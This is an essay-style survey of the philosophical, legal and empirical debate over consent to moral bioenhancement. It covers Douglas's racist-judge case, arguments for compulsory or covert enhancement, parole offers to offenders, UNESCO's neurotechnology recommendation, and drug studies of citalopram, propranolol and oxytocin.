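# Consent to moral bioenhancement and other interventions that change a person's values

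## What consent requires and what it means to change a person's values

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic means to make someone's motives or conduct morally better. Some psychiatric treatments and some kinds of persuasion can also change what a person cares about. Doctors and researchers normally need a person's consent before they intervene in that person's body or mind. But an intervention that changes a person's values may also change the standards the person used in deciding to accept it, and philosophers disagree about whether consent can make such an intervention permissible as it normally would.

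In one hypothetical case, a judge who grew up among racists still feels an aversion to members of one racial group. He knows about the aversion, thinks it unjust and wishes he did not have it. A doctor offers him a pill that weakens it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) gives the original version, in which a district judge's childhood emotional responses still bias his legal thinking. He is more inclined to steer jurors towards a guilty verdict or to recommend a harsh sentence when the defendant is African-American.

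The pill looks like an easy case for consent. The judge is a competent adult, nobody is forcing him, and he wants the result.

### The conditions of valid consent

To consent is to agree that another person may do a particular thing to you, under a certain description. A judge who agrees to "a pill that keeps you calm around certain defendants" has not thereby agreed to "a pill that changes whom you sympathise with", even if both descriptions fit the same pill. Jacobs (2023) makes the general point in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that agreeing to a treatment described one way does not entail agreeing to it described another way.

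Medicine sets a higher bar for consent than commerce does. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the requirements, which include disclosure. The doctor tells the judge what the pill does, its risks and benefits, and what else he might try. Disclosure narrows the large gap in knowledge between doctors and patients, guards against fraud, and makes it easier to hold the doctor to account. Nobody can disclose everything, so the duty covers the facts that bear on the decision. The law has used different tests to identify those facts. A court may ask what professionals customarily mention, or what a reasonable patient would want to know. The most personal test requires the doctor to mention whatever this particular patient would find relevant, given his own and possibly unreasonable idea of a good life.

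On most accounts, the purpose of disclosure is understanding, so a patient who is already a specialist in the field does not need it. Jacobs distinguishes two functions of understanding. It makes the permission real, since people cannot authorise what they have not understood, and it lets patients choose treatments that fit their values. A woman who badly wants children may choose against her values if she does not know that a treatment has a high risk of leaving her sterile. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent requires. Some think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if the patient never fully understands.

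Capacity, also called competence, is the ability to understand the relevant information and use it to make a decision. If a patient lacks capacity, the decision is instead made by a proxy or according to instructions the patient left earlier.

Consent must be voluntary, which means that the decision is free from other people's control. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than he is, or than he should be, unless he consents. If the judge agreed to take the pill because a superior threatened to publish the judge's private letters, his consent would be invalid. Ethics committees also worry about offers so attractive that they cloud a person's reasoning, but philosophers who have examined this worry tend to think it happens less often than the committees suppose.

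The last condition is the right to withdraw. A patient's refusal stands even if he agreed several times before changing his mind, and a participant in research may leave at any point. Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that this is because nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. On this view, a participant who had given up the right to leave would be under the researcher's arbitrary control, however freely he gave it up. Perhaps, then, nobody can waive the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion.

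Philosophers have offered several justifications for requiring consent. The simplest is that it protects patients, because they usually know their own good better than the doctor does and care about it more. That does not explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion. Since the 1970s the dominant justification has been autonomy, the idea that people should govern their lives by plans they have chosen themselves. Both justifications assume that a patient's idea of his own good stays stable long enough for someone to consult it.

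### Wants, beliefs and values

The judge's wish for the hearing to end on a slow afternoon is a passing want. His belief that the defendant was at the scene is either true or false, and evidence could change his mind. He values impartial justice, meaning that he cares about it for its own sake and uses it to judge his options, including the option of cutting the hearing short. His wish to stop feeling the aversion is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

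The aversion is harder to classify. It has lasted since childhood, so it is not a passing desire, and the judge sees nothing in its favour, so it is not one of his values either. Whether it is really a belief is disputed. The bioethicist John Harris holds that prejudice of this kind probably rests on false beliefs, and that education and reasoning are the obvious remedy. Douglas replies with psychological studies in which implicit racial bias was not associated with stereotyped beliefs, and with brain imaging that links the bias to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Those findings concern bias measured in the laboratory, and a bigot's settled opinions may work differently. But they make it plausible that a man could hold no false beliefs about a group and still feel an aversion to its members.

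A second-order preference does not necessarily reflect a person's values. The judge may want to lose the aversion because it wrongs the people who come before him, or because a journalist has started reading his sentencing records. The first reason comes from his sense of justice, the second only from concern for his career. A doctor cannot tell which reason he has just from hearing him say "I wish I didn't feel this."

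Changing a person's values means changing what he cares about for its own sake and uses as a standard for judging. Curing his headache or correcting his mistake about the evidence may change his judgment, but neither changes his values.

### What counts as moral enhancement

*Moral Enhancement* (Douglas 2008) defines people as morally enhancing themselves if they alter themselves in a way that may reasonably be expected to give them morally better future motives, taken in sum, than they would otherwise have had. "Taken in sum" means that the comparison covers the whole set of motives, so a pill that removed most of the judge's pity along with his aversion might fail the test. "Reasonably be expected" means that the definition can be applied before anyone takes the pill. The definition requires better motives, not better behaviour, but Douglas widened it in the later article to include either.

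The definition does not require the person's existing values to favour the change. One of Douglas's examples inadvertently shows this. A neo-Nazi goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by his fellow protesters and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and goes home with much less hatred. His motives have improved, although he did not want them to and went to the rally because he was racist.

What "morally better" means depends on the moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) contrasts three theories. A Kantian would look for a stronger capacity to examine one's motives and act on principle, an Aristotelian for whatever fosters practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume for more empathy. The right change also varies between people, since more sympathy might improve a cold person but not someone already overwhelmed by it. Douglas avoids the disagreement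 between theories by focusing on "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with good motives on every plausible theory. The two main candidates are strong racial aversion and the impulse to violent aggression.

The candidate methods differ a good deal in how long they last and how easily anyone can reverse them:

- Conventional psychiatric drugs act on the chemistry of the brain, usually for as long as the person keeps taking them.
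- Psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD produce an intense experience lasting some hours, after which some people report lasting shifts in outlook and values.
- Non-invasive stimulation sends magnetic pulses or a weak current into the brain from outside the skull.
- Electroconvulsive therapy uses a current to set off a brief seizure while the patient is under anaesthetic.
- Deep brain stimulation (DBS) delivers an adjustable current to one region of the brain through implanted electrodes.
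- Genetic means would alter inherited traits, possibly in an embryo, which cannot consent to anything.

People also try to influence their own feelings by other means. Douglas describes a serial philanderer who avoids the bars where he is tempted, and someone who sets up the television to flash images of poverty too briefly to notice, hoping to feel more sympathy for the poor. Conversation with a friend, a preacher or a chatbot can also change a person's values.

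### The central difficulty

Suppose that the pill reaches past the aversion and alters what the judge cares about. The trouble for consent then builds up in stages.

1. The judge consents with the values he has now. These determine what he thinks to ask and, on the most personal test of disclosure, what the doctor has to tell him. A fact that will matter greatly to the man he becomes may strike him today as beside the point, so disclosure can be complete by his present standards and still leave that fact out.
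2. The pill changes some of those values. To understand his choice fully, the judge would have to grasp beforehand what it is like to care about different things, and perhaps nobody can do that (philosophers discuss the problem under the name of transformative experience). Jacobs thinks that patients in this position may still be able to authorise a treatment, but cannot choose it as the one that fits their values.
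3. The judge assesses the result with his new values. Testing his capacity does not help here. Under Hong Kong's mental health ordinance, as Tan and Lim (2020), in *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies*, quote it, patients lack capacity if they cannot understand the general nature and effect of the treatment. The judge could pass that test in March and again in June, and give opposite verdicts on the pill.
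4. If the pill was a mistake by his old standards, someone has to ask to stop it, and the changed judge is the one who holds that right. He may be perfectly content. No one is threatening him, so his staying on the pill looks voluntary, yet his contentment is among the pill's effects. He keeps the right to withdraw and has lost the wish to use it.

Surrogate pregnancy is a useful comparison. Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the case of a woman who wants a fully enforceable contract to hand over the baby, even if she later develops strong maternal feelings and tries to revoke her consent. The judge's change of heart makes him less inclined to withdraw, whereas hers makes her want to, which is exactly when a right to withdraw is worth having.

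Even if the judge wanted to stop taking the pill, stopping might achieve little. Tan and Lim point out that ending a treatment that strengthens or erases memories does not undo its effects. Erased memories do not come back, and the strong memories formed under an enhancer remain. Similarly, if a few months on the pill have reshaped the judge's attachments, he can refuse the next dose, but that may not bring the old attachments back.

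Not every case of regret raises this problem. Tan and Lim compare the patient who regrets a memory treatment to a chess player who sees, just after moving, that the move will lose the game. They conclude that the decision should be judged from the earlier self's standpoint, provided that self was informed and chose freely. The analogy suits regret that comes from new information, because the chess player wants to win both before and after the move. Someone whose values have changed is more like a player who stops caring about winning after he moves, so there is no single aim by which to judge the move good or bad.

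Ordinary events such as having a child also change people's values, and they don't require formal consent. The judge's case is different because a doctor is doing something to him that would be wrong without his permission. If that permission is defective, the doctor has wronged him, even if he becomes a better man.

### Serving a person's values and replacing them

The difficulty is more serious for some changes than for others. The pill, as the doctor first described it, weakens the judge's aversion and leaves the rest of him unchanged. He already valued impartial justice, and the aversion interfered with it. After a few months he still values it and can use it to assess the pill's effects, for example by checking his sentencing records to see whether the gap between defendants has narrowed. If the pill has made him listless on the bench, he will mind for the same reasons he would have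 minded before, and he can ask to stop. His old and new values are so similar that it hardly matters which he uses to judge the pill.

A different pill might deepen the judge's compassion until he no longer cares about treating like cases alike and sentences each defendant according to how sorry he feels. Before taking it, he would have called this a corruption of his office, but afterwards he finds his old judgments heartless. A follower of Hume might see some improvement in him, and a Kantian probably would not. His consent is hard to assess because he would sincerely give opposite answers before and after the change, and he has no standard common to both outlooks for choosing between them. People may sense the danger in such changes. Douglas mentions a survey of nineteen traits in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness, although we can't tell from this whether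 they feared losing themselves or simply thought they were kind enough already.

The same drug can bring about either sort of change, depending on who takes it. Suppose a colleague of the judge considers his own aversion entirely justified and takes the first pill only to keep his job. If his convictions fade along with the feeling, he has lost something he valued. Almost everyone would say he was better without it, and the pill would count as a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition. But it would have replaced the colleague's values, whereas it served the judge's.

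Many real cases would fall somewhere between the judge and his colleague, and the person deciding may be unable to tell where. Douglas assumes, for the sake of argument, a treatment whose only effects are the psychological changes needed to improve someone's motives and the consequences of those changes. No actual drug is guaranteed to be so selective. A pill that reduces the judge's aversion might also weaken things he valued, such as his anger at cruelty or his affection for the family who raised him.

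## The case for moral bioenhancement, voluntary or imposed

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 articles, traces the debate to two papers published in the same philosophy journal in 2008. In one, Thomas Douglas argued that a person may sometimes use a drug to improve his own motives. In the other, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity urgently needs such drugs, because people can now do more damage than their moral sense equips them to avoid. Douglas assumes that people choose the drug freely, while Persson and Savulescu's argument leaves much less room for free choice.

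### Smith and the pill

Douglas was attacking what he calls the Bioconservative Thesis, which holds that biomedical enhancement would be wrong even if it were possible and legal. Many defenders of the thesis complain that enhancement harms people who go without it, as when a cleverer applicant takes the job. Better motives largely escape that complaint, since other people usually gain from them. To refute a claim that enhancement is always wrong, Douglas needs only one permissible case, and he builds it around a man called Smith on five assumptions:

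1. By taking a pill or something like it, Smith can expect to have better motives than he otherwise would.
2. Without it he can expect to have some motives that are actually bad, and not just less than ideal.
3. The pill works by weakening one or more of his emotions.
4. Its only effects are the psychological changes necessary for the better motives, and whatever follows from those changes.
5. Smith is free to refuse, and if he accepts he does so for the best possible reasons.

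Smith seems to have a reason to take the pill, Douglas argues, because his case resembles that of Jones, who could get the same result by reflecting on her bad feelings and working against them. Jones plainly has a reason to try, and whatever explains it (the good consequences, or her concern for others) seems to apply to Smith too. Michael Sandel has objected that enhancement shows too little acceptance of what we are given, but Douglas finds it odd to ask a man to accept his own bad motives. He also finds no sense of "unnatural" that would count against the pill. If the word means supernatural, pills are not unnatural. If it means unfamiliar, that matters only because the effects are harder to predict. If it means artificial, schooling is artificial as well.

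Douglas examines an objection about free-riding in particular detail. In his example, two fishermen agree to a daily quota in a depleted bay. Neither can see the other's catch, but each can see the other's motives. One has fixed motives, and he keeps the quota if they are good and breaks it if they are bad. The other does whatever benefits him most. Douglas gives two versions of this self-interested fisherman, Jim and Sam, with different payoffs.

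| Self-interested fisherman's choice | Payoff if his partner keeps the quota | Payoff if his partner overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps the quota | 10 | 5 |
| Jim overfishes | 11 | 1 |
| Sam keeps the quota | 10 | 1 |
| Sam overfishes | 9 | 5 |

With a bad partner, Jim keeps the quota because his payoff is 5 rather than 1. If the partner takes a moral enhancer, Jim starts overfishing because his payoff is then 11 rather than 10. Sam does the reverse and becomes honest when his partner does. Douglas concludes that Smith's improvement probably would not increase free-riding overall. This conclusion is one of the weaker steps in the article, because the payoffs show that either effect is possible but not how often each occurs.

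If the rest of the reasoning holds, it would probably be permissible for Smith to take the pill. Douglas acknowledges that this conclusion is narrow. He leaves open whether anyone should develop such drugs or whether governments should allow them, since people might also use them to become more selfish. The assumptions also remove most of what makes consent difficult, because Smith faces no side effects or pressure and nobody has to work out whether his reasons are good.

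### The argument from catastrophic harm

Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, restate their case and defend it against John Harris. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology lets small numbers of people do enormous harm, and more people are acquiring that power.
2. Human moral feeling evolved in small groups, and is weak towards strangers and the distant future.
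3. Traditional moral education improves people too slowly.
4. Humanity should therefore seek biomedical means of moral improvement and apply them.

Persson and Savulescu first argue that harming is easier than benefiting. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, whereas someone who released the virus in every major airport could start a global epidemic far sooner. The worst case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris objects that whoever kills a man about to set off a doomsday machine saves the world just as quickly as the man would have destroyed it. They reply that the rescuer has saved it only until the next such man comes along. The reply seems right, but they give the comparison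 more space than it needs, since if a few people can kill everyone, that is alarming enough however easy rescue may be.

In the middle of the last century, only a handful of states had such power. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of individuals will acquire it in this one, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism, and that some of them are bound to be wicked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people have the means, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given decade. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A treatment that cut everybody's chance by nine-tenths would lower this to about 10% a decade, but over ten decades the risk would again reach about 63%. If the danger comes from rare individuals, a treatment has to reach nearly all of them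 and work extremely well, and Persson and Savulescu don't estimate how likely that is.

The evidence for the evolutionary premise is more mixed. Persson and Savulescu take altruism and a sense of justice to be the core moral dispositions, and infer that they have a biological basis partly from similarities between identical twins. They also cite claims that women are on average more altruistic than men, but this is weak support because boys and girls are also brought up differently. Harris thinks evolution has given people a vigorous sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say that people mostly apply it only within their own group, and cite Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as examples.

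They cite a figure that makes the premise less worrying. Steven Pinker estimates that wars as deadly as those of a typical tribal society would have killed two billion people in the twentieth century, instead of 100 million. That decline happened without biological enhancement. They answer that one outbreak of violence could now end all life, but this repeats the earlier point about weapons.

Weak concern for strangers also explains some dangers much better than others. It may well help explain why rich countries do so little about climate change. Making even half the population care more would do some good there, because those people would presumably pollute less. But someone who wants to release a plague has something worse wrong with them than ordinary indifference, and improving half the population may do nothing to stop them.

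Persson and Savulescu argue that moral education works slowly, citing how little people have improved since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. They think this is because knowing what is right does not make people want it strongly enough. Harris thinks education has done rather well, and that virulent racism now affects only a minority. Persson and Savulescu suspect that much anti-racism is superficial and disappears when resources run short. Neither side has a measure of moral progress that could settle the disagreement. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, thinks war and climate change both come mostly from economic and political inequality, and that removing the institutional rewards for selfishness would achieve more than any drug. His argument is persuasive about climate change but less so about a lone attacker with a laboratory.

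Someone who accepts all three premises might still hesitate to accept the conclusion. Persson and Savulescu admit that developing the techniques may take too long. They also want to speed up science to find them, although faster science spreads the weapons. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement (2014)* challenges their assumption that making people cleverer and making them morally better are separable aims.

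Sparrow raises what he calls a bootstrapping problem. If people are too selfish to be trusted with the technology they have, there is little reason to trust them with drugs that alter motives. A government would find it easier to make its citizens docile than to make them good. He adds that a society with strong enough democratic safeguards to use moral enhancement safely would probably not need it. That claim is too strong, since well-governed countries have produced mass murderers.

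### What counts as morally better

Sparrow also objects to the label "moral bioenhancement". Gas that puts an attacker to sleep prevents an assault, but it doesn't make the attacker more moral. Changing someone's feelings isn't clearly enough either. If it were, whisky would make people more moral whenever it gave them the courage to do the right thing. Ecstasy encourages compassion, but it may make people behave worse when morality requires them to follow abstract principles or consider people far away.

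On many accounts, acting morally means acting for the right reasons. A woman who helps a stranger because he is in need would not have been moved in the same way if he had needed nothing. If a drug made her warm to everyone, her warmth would not depend on his need. Sparrow notes that a drug would have to be remarkable to make people love only what deserves love. He concludes that calling such drugs moral enhancers presupposes a roughly consequentialist view, on which what matters is better behaviour. Kantians and virtue ethicists would ask whether the person had become better at recognising reasons and acting on them.

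Douglas has a partial answer, because his pill removes an obstacle rather than supplying a feeling. The judge whose aversion fades can weigh the evidence about a black defendant as he would for anyone else, so his verdicts follow the reasons more closely. Sparrow concedes something like this in a footnote about drugs that calm rage, but he still thinks that a person who does right because of a drug acts less fully for the reasons he comes to embrace. Yet a good night's sleep can also help a judge think fairly, and few people would say that it made his reasons less his own.

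The disagreement becomes harder to avoid when a government runs the programme. Officials would have to decide how much altruism and how much justice to aim for, and what to do when the two conflict, even though almost everybody favours both in the abstract. A judge who stops treating like cases alike because he pities every defendant has become more altruistic but less just. Sparrow points out that any such programme would impose a contested ideal of character on citizens who reject it. He also worries that rulers would use a bogus science of moral enhancement as proof of their own superiority, and that people would find its results hard to disprove.

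### From volunteers to compulsion

A person who intends to murder millions is unlikely to volunteer for treatment. Persson and Savulescu argued in their original 2008 paper that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least inclined to take it, so there are strong reasons to make it compulsory if it is ever safe and effective. Compulsion is tempting because, in the invented example above, the 63% figure would not fall if only harmless people volunteered.

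Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, shares much of Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis. He thinks that people often fail to do what they believe is right, and that greater intelligence will not solve this problem. But he rejects compulsion, which he says they "used to promote", and proposes that people choose enhancement for themselves. He holds that a freely chosen change does not reduce a person's freedom. Harris holds the contrary view that moral action requires the freedom to do wrong. Rakić's proposal suits problems to which ordinary people each contribute a little. It offers no obvious way to deal with the rare attacker, and the paper's title suggests he is willing to say that survival does not justify everything.

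In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) argues that everyone should receive a substance that makes them morally better, and that nobody should know about it. He had earlier argued only that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, sets out the reasoning and replies to it.

Crutchfield treats compulsory enhancement as a matter of public health, like vaccination, because it aims to protect whole populations. He argues that it should be secret. Under an open programme, some people would evade treatment, which would raise the risk of catastrophe, and others would suffer from knowing that the state had overridden their wishes. The state would also have to fine, isolate or imprison those who refused. A secret programme would avoid these problems and treat everyone alike. Crutchfield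 concedes that secrecy damages transparency and probably trust, but thinks utility, liberty, equality and fairness matter more.

Austin-Eames's most useful reply is that preventing catastrophe might justify deceiving the public, but the secret programme would only make catastrophe less likely than the open one would, and nobody knows by how much. He imagines a government disguising Covid vaccines as flu vaccines to reach the 3% of people in the UK who were refusing them in the summer of 2021. That small gain would not have justified the deception. The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because people who refuse a vaccine are not unusually dangerous, whereas the few who avoid a moral enhancer might include exactly the people it was meant for.

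A covert program would also require a great many people to keep quiet, and if one of them talked, the public might stop trusting ordinary vaccines as well. Secrecy doesn't leave people freer either, because, as Austin-Eames says, an obstacle is still in someone's way even if he doesn't know about it.

The two sides disagree about how knowing about the programme would benefit people's autonomy. Zambrano, another of Crutchfield's critics, argued that people who knew about it could reject the values it gave them. Crutchfield answered that the programme would then not work. Austin-Eames doubts that people could reject those values, since nobody can stop valuing a loved one's welfare merely by learning where the attitude came from. He argues instead that an open programme at least lets people refuse the drug and accept the punishment. That is a real advantage, but a person who takes the drug to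 stay out of prison has not consented to it, because they acted under threat.

Crutchfield counts secrecy as an advantage for authenticity, because people accept new values more readily as their own when they don't know that someone installed them. It is hard to see this as a benefit to the person, since his acceptance depends on not knowing the fact most likely to change his mind. He also loses the right to withdraw, because he can't ask to stop a treatment he doesn't know he is receiving. Anyone who finds this intolerable can use Crutchfield's conditional to argue that if enhancement must not be covert, it must not be compulsory either. That argument depends on the conditional being true, which Austin-Eames gives fair grounds for doubting.

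### Offers to offenders

Governments also bargain with offenders over treatment. Persson and Savulescu give the example of hormonal castration, which uses drugs to reduce a paedophile's sex drive and with it the risk that he will offend. Some American states, including California, have tied such drugs to parole for certain sex offences. This can count as moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, because weakening a man's desire to abuse children improves his motives. Sparrow would presumably ask whether the man had come to see why abuse is wrong.

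Suppose a prisoner has six years left of a just sentence. The state offers to release him now if he takes the drug, and if he refuses, he serves the six years. However unpleasant prison is, this is not coercion in the usual sense, because refusing leaves him no worse off than he was before the offer, or than he should be.

Small changes turn the offer into a threat. If the prisoner has already earned his release under the ordinary rules, and the parole board holds him until he agrees, then refusing leaves him worse off than he should be. The same is true if the legislature has lengthened sentences to make the bargain attractive, or if the prison is so violent that nobody should have to live there. Whether the offer coerces him therefore depends on what the state owes him if he refuses, which people with different views of just punishment will dispute.

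His right to withdraw needs similar care. If he stops the drug after a year and goes back to serve the rest of his original sentence, the state has only undone the bargain, but if it adds time for stopping, it is threatening him. Even without added time, the prospect of going back may put heavy pressure on a man who by then has a job and a flat to stay on the drug.

A person can accept an offer without being coerced and still give poor consent. For instance, a paedophile might be offered a drug that suppresses sexual desire without being told how it will affect the rest of his life. Persson and Savulescu say that the drug doesn't reduce his freedom, because the law already forbids what he wants to do. But they admit that it takes away lawful sexual enjoyment too, and they would prefer a treatment that redirected his desires towards adults.

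Savulescu, Douglas and Persson suggest in *Reply to Commentaries* that enhancement most plausibly preserves autonomy when the person autonomously chooses it and it weakens a desire that was restricting his autonomy. A prisoner who hates his urges to abuse children and has failed to control them may meet both conditions if he chooses a drug that weakens them. Another prisoner who sees nothing wrong with the same urges may understand the drug just as well and consent to it so that he can go home, but he is giving up a desire he endorses. Savulescu and colleagues also hold that overriding autonomy may sometimes be justified. If the state is relying on that claim to treat the second prisoner, it should defend the treatment as a way of protecting children and not rely solely on his consent.

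### What the law allows

European law protects mental integrity, roughly a person's security against interference with their mind. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity, and requires free and informed consent in medicine and biology. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The European Court of Human Rights also interprets the right to private life as covering psychological integrity. States may interfere with that right for purposes such as public safety, but only under a law that people can find out about and only as far as necessary. A compulsory programme would have difficulty meeting those conditions, especially if it were secret.

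Some lawyers and scientists want additional "neurorights". In a report, UNESCO's bioethics committee asked whether existing human rights were adequate or people needed new ones, including a right to mental integrity. According to Journalist Support (2022), the committee considered that neurorights partly restate rights already recognised in international law, though they deserve emphasis.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, and it took effect on 12 November (Smedley 2025). Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that, under the Recommendation, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and their consent must be free and informed. States should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use it for enhancement, as well as enhancement uses that undermine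 dignity or identity. The summary from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions adds that states should not allow neurotechnology to be used for social control or to force people to conform.

Read literally, the ban on indirect pressure would rule out offering a prisoner early release in exchange for an enhancing brain implant, even if the offer is not coercive. But the Recommendation is "non-binding guidance" (UN News, 2025), so governments can choose whether to turn it into law. It also distinguishes enhancement from therapy, and a state could describe the treatment of a sex offender as therapy. Drugs may fall outside it altogether, because the commissions' summary defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system, and gives headbands and implants as examples. A prisoner considering a hormone injection would probably have to rely on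 national law and the older human rights treaties.

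## What drugs and brain stimulation have been shown to do to moral attitudes

No existing drug does what the pills in the philosophers' examples do. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave healthy volunteers one dose of an ordinary medicine and tested them over the next few hours. The drugs tested include citalopram (an antidepressant), levodopa (for Parkinson's disease), propranolol (for high blood pressure and anxiety), and oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding that is given as a nasal spray.

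### Citalopram, levodopa and the price of a shock

Citalopram prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Molly Crockett and colleagues, in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), tested whether the drug changes how people judge harm. According to NEJM's summary, 24 healthy volunteers each took citalopram, a placebo and a comparison drug, atomoxetine, at different times, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

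The volunteers judged dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In a typical example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. On citalopram, people were less likely to approve of the killing, but only when the harm was as vivid as pushing someone to his death. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. On citalopram, they rejected fewer unfair offers.

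Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that the effect on the dilemmas came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on empathy. This may not replicate, because dividing 24 people into two groups leaves very few in each. If it does, it counts against Persson and Savulescu's proposal, because the drug had the least effect on the people they would most want to treat.

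People may not act as they say they would in hypothetical trolley problems, so the next experiment used real electric shocks and money. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. Another 86 received either 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine levels in the brain, or a placebo. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went sometimes to the volunteer and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and the experimenters carried it out.

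Crockett and colleagues fitted a formula to these choices. Without its adjustment for people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, it is:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here ΔV is how attractive switching from one option to the other is, Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures how much the person minds the shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit. At a κ of 0.5, one shock cancels out one unit of money, and at 0.75 it cancels out three. Each person has one κ for their own shocks and another for the stranger's.

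On placebo, people wanted an average of 44p per shock to hurt the stranger and 35p to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised these amounts to 73p and 60p. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. Based on the reported statistics, the effect on κ works out at about half a standard deviation for the stranger and slightly more for oneself, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

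Levodopa did not significantly change either κ, but it reduced the difference between them, and people on it gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on placebo did. This evidence is weaker because the reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a direct test of whether the two drugs had different effects on the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

Crockett and colleagues found that neither drug changed how much pain people could feel. Citalopram also worked just as well when people had to press a button to reduce the shocks, so it wasn't just making them slow to press buttons. But it made people protect themselves about as much as it made them protect the stranger, which looks more like a general reluctance to cause pain than new concern for other people.

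Some other experiments suggest that citalopram increases cooperation. Siegel and Crockett describe one in which two weeks of the drug made people less self-interested in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* tested a prediction registered in advance and also found more cooperation on citalopram, but it describes its support for the wider theory as tentative.

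### Propranolol and racial bias

The drug most like the judge's pill is propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in fear and arousal. In *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias* (2012), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues gave 40 mg of it to 18 white volunteers, mostly students, and a placebo to 18 others. Two hours later the volunteers took the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as they can. If a person is slower when black faces share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words, the delay counts as implicit bias.

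The average score was 1.02 on placebo and 0.26 on propranolol, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. About a third of the people on propranolol, and nobody on placebo, had scores in the opposite direction. The drug did not affect the volunteers' ratings of how warmly they felt towards black and white people.

The same group ran a second study with brain scans, reported in *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2015). They gave 40 white volunteers either the same dose of propranolol or a placebo. The average scores were 0.81 on placebo and 0.46 on propranolol, and stated attitudes again did not change. The difference in scores was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.08. One of the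 researchers in both studies was Julian Savulescu, who had already argued in print for developing moral enhancers. A study by an independent team would be a better check, though his involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

The scans also complicate Douglas's argument. He cited evidence linking racial bias to the amygdala, but Terbeck and colleagues found no difference in the amygdala's response to black and white faces. Propranolol reduced the response to black faces in the thalamus and in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps people recognise faces. So the drug might alter how people categorise faces and have little to do with fear.

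Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre after the first study that propranolol might be changing implicit responses in general, or that the result might be a side effect of a slower heart rate. In the second study, heart rates two hours after the dose were about 13 beats a minute lower on propranolol than on placebo.

It is also unclear how well an IAT score predicts what someone will do. Terbeck and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it predicted discrimination better than people's stated attitudes did. But in the study closest to the judge's situation, *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, researchers asked white Americans how far they supported a black plaintiff in a legal case. Scores on an ordinary race IAT did not predict their answers, though scores on a narrower IAT about black people's hair did.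 If the judge's case is similar, propranolol could improve his score without changing his rulings.

### Oxytocin, trust and favouritism

In 2005, Ernst Fehr's team published the first evidence that oxytocin makes people more trusting. They used the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to hand to a stranger who may not give any back. Reporters came to call oxytocin the "love hormone".

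*Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, 2011) found that oxytocin made men favor their own group. In five double-blind experiments, men sprayed oxytocin or a placebo into their noses and then did tasks involving their own group and outsiders. According to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, 280 Dutch men took part. Those given oxytocin were quicker to link pleasant words with Dutch names than with German or Arab ones. They were also more inclined to credit Dutch people with complex emotions such as hope and embarrassment.

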